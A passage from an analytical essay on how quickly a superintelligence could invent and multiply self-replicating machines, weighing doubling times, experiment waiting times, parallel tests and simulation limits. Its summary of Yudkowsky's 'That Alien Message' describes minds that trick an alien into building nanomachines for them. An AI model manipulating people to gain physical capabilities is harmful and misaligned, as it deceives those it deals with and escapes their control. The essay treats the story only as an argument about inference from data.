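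"Weeks" may be slightly too slow for a system with 1,000-kilometre lines. Binder's doubling time of 16 days includes the energy needed to build fairly conventional factories. If molecular machines could build those factories with almost no energy, the system could double in about nine days, or about four if every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to produce. No real process reaches that minimum, so a week or so seems a reasonable guess. For a system with 3,000-kilometre lines, Binder's range of weeks still looks right.

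### How much faster than a year

The table compares these speeds with an economy that doubles once a year, the usual estimate for automated factories.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Times faster than yearly doubling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, with the best use of existing methods | 4 to 8 months | 1.5 to 3 | Calculated from industrial records |
| Machine shops and machine tools, with everything else supplied | 2 to 3 weeks | about 20 | Calculated from industrial records |
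| Solar power with factories beside the panels | 10 days | about 35 | Detailed design that nobody has built |
| Energy supply of a local nanotechnological economy | several days | roughly 100 | Not ruled out by physics |
| Algae | 2 hours | about 4,000 | Observed |
| Drexler's factory, with power and ingredients supplied | 1 hour | about 9,000 | Theoretical design |

Only the first row describes a whole economy, and it gives the slowest growth. Every faster row leaves out something an economy needs. A superintelligence might supply what is missing, most plausibly by designing machines, chips and buildings that reproduce as quickly as the solar power system. The economy would then double every two weeks or so, about 25 times as fast as the factory-based estimate. This is conjecture, but it requires no new physics. Doubling in days would also require atomically precise manufacturing to work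 and nearly all production to be local. A doubling time of hours is credible only for thin films of simple machines, or for equipment that gets its inputs from a slower economy.

A new replicator would also have to start small. Everything that people have built weighs roughly a trillion tonnes, so a one-kilogram replicator would need about 50 doublings to match it. That would take seven weeks if it doubled every day, or almost two years if it doubled every fortnight. Over the longer period, an economy of ordinary automated factories that doubled once a year would grow only about fourfold.

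## Whether intelligence can replace experiments and waiting

A superintelligence would have to invent a new kind of machine before multiplying it. Cotra expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies as advanced as molecular nanotechnology in only a year or two. That estimate could be right if inventors today spend most of their time thinking, but it is probably far too short if they spend most of it waiting for parts to arrive, samples to age and tests to finish.

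### Rounds of thinking and waiting

Suppose a project takes *N* rounds. In each round, engineers think for a time *h* and then wait for a time *w* while somebody builds and tests what they designed. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as they do, the project takes

*T* = *N*(*h*/*s* + *w*)

A ten-year project might have 12 rounds, each with seven months of thinking and three months of physical work, which is about as long as a trial batch of advanced chips takes. Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which runs at 200 times human speed, would do each round's thinking in a day. It would still wait three months for each result, so the project would take just over three years. An AI a million times as fast as a person would finish less than two weeks sooner. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If 30% of a job always takes the same time, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 3.3 times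 as fast.

But intelligence could also change *N* and *w*. The table applies three such changes to the same project, one after another.

| Change | Rounds | Wait per round | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking only | 12 | 3 months | 3 years |
| Better design settles half the questions by calculation | 6 | 3 months | 18 months |
| Each round tests two questions at once | 3 | 3 months | 9 months |
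| Smaller apparatus gives results in a third of the time | 3 | 1 month | 3 months |

None of these changes is extreme, but their effects multiply, so three years of waiting becomes three months. Steps that can't be shortened then take up a larger share of the total time. If the finished machine also had to pass a six-month test at full size, the project would take nine months, and further improvements to the earlier rounds could save at most three.

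### Testing many designs at once

Parallel tests work best when the questions are independent. If the project had 12 such yes-or-no questions, engineers could answer all of them in one round with at most 24 prototypes. If the right answer to each question depended on the others, they would need 2^*k* prototypes, one for each combination of answers, to settle *k* questions in one round.

| Questions settled per round | Rounds | Prototypes per round | Prototypes in total | Total waiting |
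|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 3 years |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 18 months |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 9 months |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 6 months |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3 months |

Cutting the number of rounds from 12 to three only doubles the number of prototypes, while cutting it from three to one multiplies them by 85. An economy with plenty of robots could build 4,096 trial gearboxes but not 4,096 trial chip factories. The calculation also assumes that the engineers know every question in advance. If a prototype cracks for a reason nobody considered, they need at least one more round to test the repair.

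### Making each test quicker

Smaller apparatus often gives faster results. The time heat takes to spread through a sample rises with the square of its thickness, so a sample a tenth as thick heats through in a hundredth of the time. Heating a material can also speed up its ageing. Many chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10 °C, so a plastic film kept 40 °C above its normal temperature might age by a year in 23 days. This test would mislead if the heat caused damage that never happens outdoors, or if the film's failure outdoors was due to wind.

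Small tests can also miss effects that appear only at full size, including in AI research. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An automated researcher with a small budget might try such an idea, see no benefit and drop it.

The critics who find *AI 2027* too conservative think that laboratories would improve quickly. For example, engineered cells could serve as cheap microscopes and sensors that multiply on their own. Smaller tools would give faster results, which would help make still smaller tools. If each of the 12 rounds made the next one 20% shorter, the waiting would total 14 months instead of 36. But the first four rounds would still take almost nine months, because the AI would have to start with existing laboratories.

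### How much a mind could infer from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks people learn far less from their data than they could. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker. Over seven weeks, the flickers transmit about four million bits, which turn out to be a picture of a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and after the third, physicists can predict the next ones quite well. Eventually, people learn the aliens' psychology, get onto their internet and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients for nanomachines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the aliens.

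Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity as a possible theory, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. The amount anyone can learn from data is limited, but the limit is very high. In principle, 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

The story is weaker support for a takeoff in months. People in it think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, whereas Agent-5 would do less than two years' worth of thinking in three days. The people in the story also need more data. After ten years analysing the first picture, physicists have two leading theories, and the opening two minutes of the second picture rule one out.

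A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple wouldn't reveal even Newton's theory of gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence that masses don't attract each other. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

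Some readers answered that an ideal reasoner would do better than a person solving a physics problem. The basic laws might fit into a kilobyte of computer code, and a picture contains far more information than that. But the reasoner would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet, at a fruit, and it couldn't be sure that the picture was real. The pictures of an apple and grass that titotal used were both computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

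The two positions are compatible, because thinking of a theory is much easier than confirming it. Engineers usually need confirmation. They already have the relevant laws of physics but often lack a number, such as how quickly a coating cracks. Titotal accepts that a real superintelligence would start with all of published science instead of three frames of video. How much it could do without new experiments therefore depends on how many discoveries can be made from existing data.

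### Amodei's returns to intelligence

There are probably quite a few such discoveries in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses this example to argue that more talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments or luck.

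Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. A laboratory waiting for mice to grow old gains little from more geniuses, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Over time, the AI could find ways around many of these, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

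He estimates that AI could deliver the next 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to the idea of 1,000 years in 5–10, which is at least as fast on average. Both views can make sense under the rounds model. If every discovery needs three years of experiments, no number of laboratories will finish one in the first year, but ten thousand projects that start together could all finish in the third.

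Amodei has kept roughly to this schedule. In 2024 he wrote that the medical advances might arrive in 7–12 years on an aggressive timeline, or 2031 to 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, which gives the same dates despite rapid progress in AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if present trends continue for another year or two.

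Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress, because human imperfections, institutions and laws are harder to overcome than Amodei thinks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators, who held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because their rules require 15 days' public notice. Delays like this are part of *w*, but a government could remove them by changing the rules, as happens in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*.

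Better inventions can also take less time to test. Amodei blames much of the slowness of drug trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect rises with the inverse square of its size, so an effect a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many patients. Similarly, an afternoon of testing is enough to show that a motor uses half as much power, but showing that a bearing lasts 1% longer could take thousands of bearings and months of running. A superintelligence looking for large improvements would therefore have less testing to do than engineers refining a mature design.

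### Chips and bulldozers

Bob McGrew led research at OpenAI and now runs Arda, a start-up that automates factories. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his argument on the No Priors podcast that the need for physical resources to run experiments would stop AI from improving itself without limit. He says that when he ran research at OpenAI in 2024, progress depended on how many chips the company had, where they were and how they were connected, rather than on the number of researchers. He therefore disagrees with the many people in Silicon Valley who expect that automating 90% of AI researchers' work would make progress ten times as fast, and that automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast.

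McGrew estimates that AI companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could from their chips. Full automation might raise this to 90%, which would make research about 2.6 times as productive. Going from 90% to 99% would raise productivity by only another 10%. He expects a large one-time jump, after which companies would again be waiting for chips. He thinks progress in the physical world would also have to wait for equipment, since even an AI that could design a structure around the Sun would need bulldozers to build its first bulldozer factory.

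The 100% figure is the weak point of McGrew's ceiling, which holds only for methods that researchers can already imagine. A new algorithm could let one chip do the work of ten, so the same chips could make more discoveries.

His point about factories is stronger, and his company has some figures for how long physical rounds take. A traditional automated production line takes about six months to build and may be useless if the shape of a part changes. Human workers can learn a new task in a day, and a plant that relies on them can introduce a new design in seven days. Arda wants to bring automated lines down to seven days too, using camera-equipped robot arms that adjust to small differences between parts. Each round would then be about 26 times shorter. Arda's software also cut the time an engineer needed to simulate the assembly of one device from several days to 90 minutes, but this saves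 thinking time rather than time spent on physical work.

McGrew expects an industrial explosion in which factories design and build other factories, and he thinks these factories could one day spread through the galaxy. He disagrees with people who expect the explosion to happen inside a data centre.

### Evidence from mathematics and AI research

AI has made the most progress in fields with no physical waiting, as we would expect if that waiting is what slows research. A computer can check a proof without anyone building anything, so in mathematics *w* is close to zero and research gets almost the full benefit of faster thinking. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) takes this progress as a guide to other fields that give clear answers. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the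 best experts in every field by 2030. But an AI as good as the best materials scientist would still have to wait for samples.

AI research lies between mathematics and engineering, because its experiments take hours and use expensive chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses such experiments. The AI under test describes an experiment, a separate AI programmer carries it out on a single chip, and the first AI reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt at a task gets up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programmer and limits. The best expert attempt at each of the eight tasks is the standard.

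Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), needing less than half the chip time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. If a superintelligence were only this much better at choosing physical experiments, the three years of waiting in the ten-year project would fall to about 16 months.

AI's efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That can't continue for long, because after two more years the AI would need only four minutes of chip time to match an expert's 40 hours, which is hardly enough to train and score one model. AI is quickly learning to reach known levels of performance with fewer experiments, but the quality of its final results when it uses the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months. The slower trend is probably the better guide for inventing a self-replicator,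 which no expert has ever done.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to machines:

- Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick and precise scores. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.
- The best experts first measured how much results varied by luck, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Physical tests usually vary more than computer runs, so this mistake would cost more in a workshop.
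- None of the 540 AI submissions that they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the test says little about who is better at invention.
- The tasks came ready-made. Choosing a worthwhile problem is also part of research, and it is hard to score. When Anthropic built a test of how well AI judges research proposals, it estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

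Jaffe and Sherburn also note that extra time and extra chips aren't interchangeable, because more time allows more rounds of learning, while more chips allow only more experiments in each round. Their results are for a single chip running one experiment after another, so they bear on the number of rounds, the part of the problem that robots and money can't easily solve.

### Predicting a result instead of waiting for it

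An AI that could predict the result of an experiment wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments whose scores they already knew. The simplest guess is that the next score will be the same as the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that simple guess and the limit. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030.

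This is less than one might expect, since the experiments were computer programs that the AI could read in full, with no physical faults such as a dirty lens or a bad batch of steel to affect the results. Longer thinking didn't replace many experiments either. Thinking much more between experiments made Opus 5.0 about 1.4 times as efficient, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true gain could be zero.

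Developers of plant-based foods must wait for panels of tasters to evaluate their products. Drug and materials researchers have computer models that quickly estimate how a molecule will behave, but, according to *TasteBench* (2026), nobody has an equivalent for taste. The project collected more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 foods and tested whether AI could predict which of two similar foods people would prefer. The best model was right 68% of the time, about as accurate as a panel of two people.

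A model that good could rule out some poor recipes before anyone cooked them, but people would still have to taste the promising ones. It also needed thousands of earlier tastings to learn from. Prediction often requires many early experiments to avoid later ones, which is still worthwhile if the early ones can all run at the same time.

### Where simulation fails

The critics of *AI 2027* expect simulations to improve enormously and replace much physical testing. This is reasonable for parts whose behaviour engineers already understand, but there are three main difficulties with the rest.

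The most common obstacle to replacing experiments with simulations is missing data. To simulate a robot's elbow, an engineer has to know how its materials bend, rub and wear. If nobody has measured this, more computing power won't help. A simulation also leaves out whatever its programmers didn't think of, such as dust in the grease. But measuring the properties of a thousand materials in parallel is easy, and a superintelligence could use the results in every later design.

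Chaos is harder to overcome because small errors keep doubling, so more accurate measurements extend predictions only a little. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. Amodei says that even an extremely powerful AI could predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than we can.

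Chaos is less of a problem for machines than for weather forecasts, because engineers can choose what they build. Nobody can predict every swirl of air over a wing, but the lift depends mostly on averages. A robot arm doesn't need a long forecast, because it can measure its own position a thousand times a second and correct small errors before they grow.

Quantum mechanics also limits what can be calculated, because an exact description of *n* interacting particles with two possible states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for many ordinary materials but are unreliable where electrons strongly influence one another, as in the ceramic superconductors that surprised physicists in 1986. Quantum computers could handle some of these calculations,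 and the critics expect superintelligences to build them, but these computers still wouldn't supply measurements that nobody has made.

Small errors in calculated energies matter a great deal in chemistry because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 10 kilojoules per mole, about 3% of the strength of a typical bond between carbon atoms, changes a reaction's rate more than fiftyfold. This is a serious difficulty for molecular factories, but a designer can allow for it with a safety margin. To meet Drexler's error rate of one in a trillion, the energy barrier to the wrong reaction must be about 70 kilojoules per mole higher than the barrier to the right one. If the calculated difference could be off by 10 kilojoules per mole, the designer can require it to be at least 80.

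More generally, the critics recommend using only designs that are both useful and easy to simulate accurately. Engineers already do much the same when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require. But this restriction may exclude some of the best designs. For molecular factories, a wider margin also leaves fewer suitable reactions, which would matter if Smalley was right that there are few to begin with.

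### Which machines would take longest

These arguments imply very different delays for different machines. A simpler robot arm or machine tool would use familiar parts, so a well-equipped workshop could build and test a version in perhaps a week. Twenty rounds would take less than five months. Chips would take longer, since even four rounds of three months each would take a year.

Binder's plastic solar film is an intermediate case. Five rounds of accelerated ageing at 23 days each would take about four months, and a full outdoor test would take another year. But an economy that doubled every 16 days could start mass production before that test finished, since early failures would hardly slow its growth.

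Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments atomically precise manufacturing would need, because the first tools don't exist yet. Thirty rounds of a week each would take seven months, while 200 rounds of a month each would take almost 17 years. Thinking faster would hardly change either figure. Better design and smaller tools could cut the 17 years to something like seven months, but we can't infer from an AI's success in mathematics that they would. Molecular nanotechnology could therefore take only a year or two to develop, but Cotra's claim needs evidence about the experiments as well as about the AI.

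Even several years of experiments might not delay the economy much. In Binder's model, electricity takes about four years to double for the first time, so a superintelligence that developed a better replicator in three years would have it ready before the doubling was complete. But its laboratories would need robots and equipment while both were scarce, and each robot testing prototypes would be one fewer building factories.
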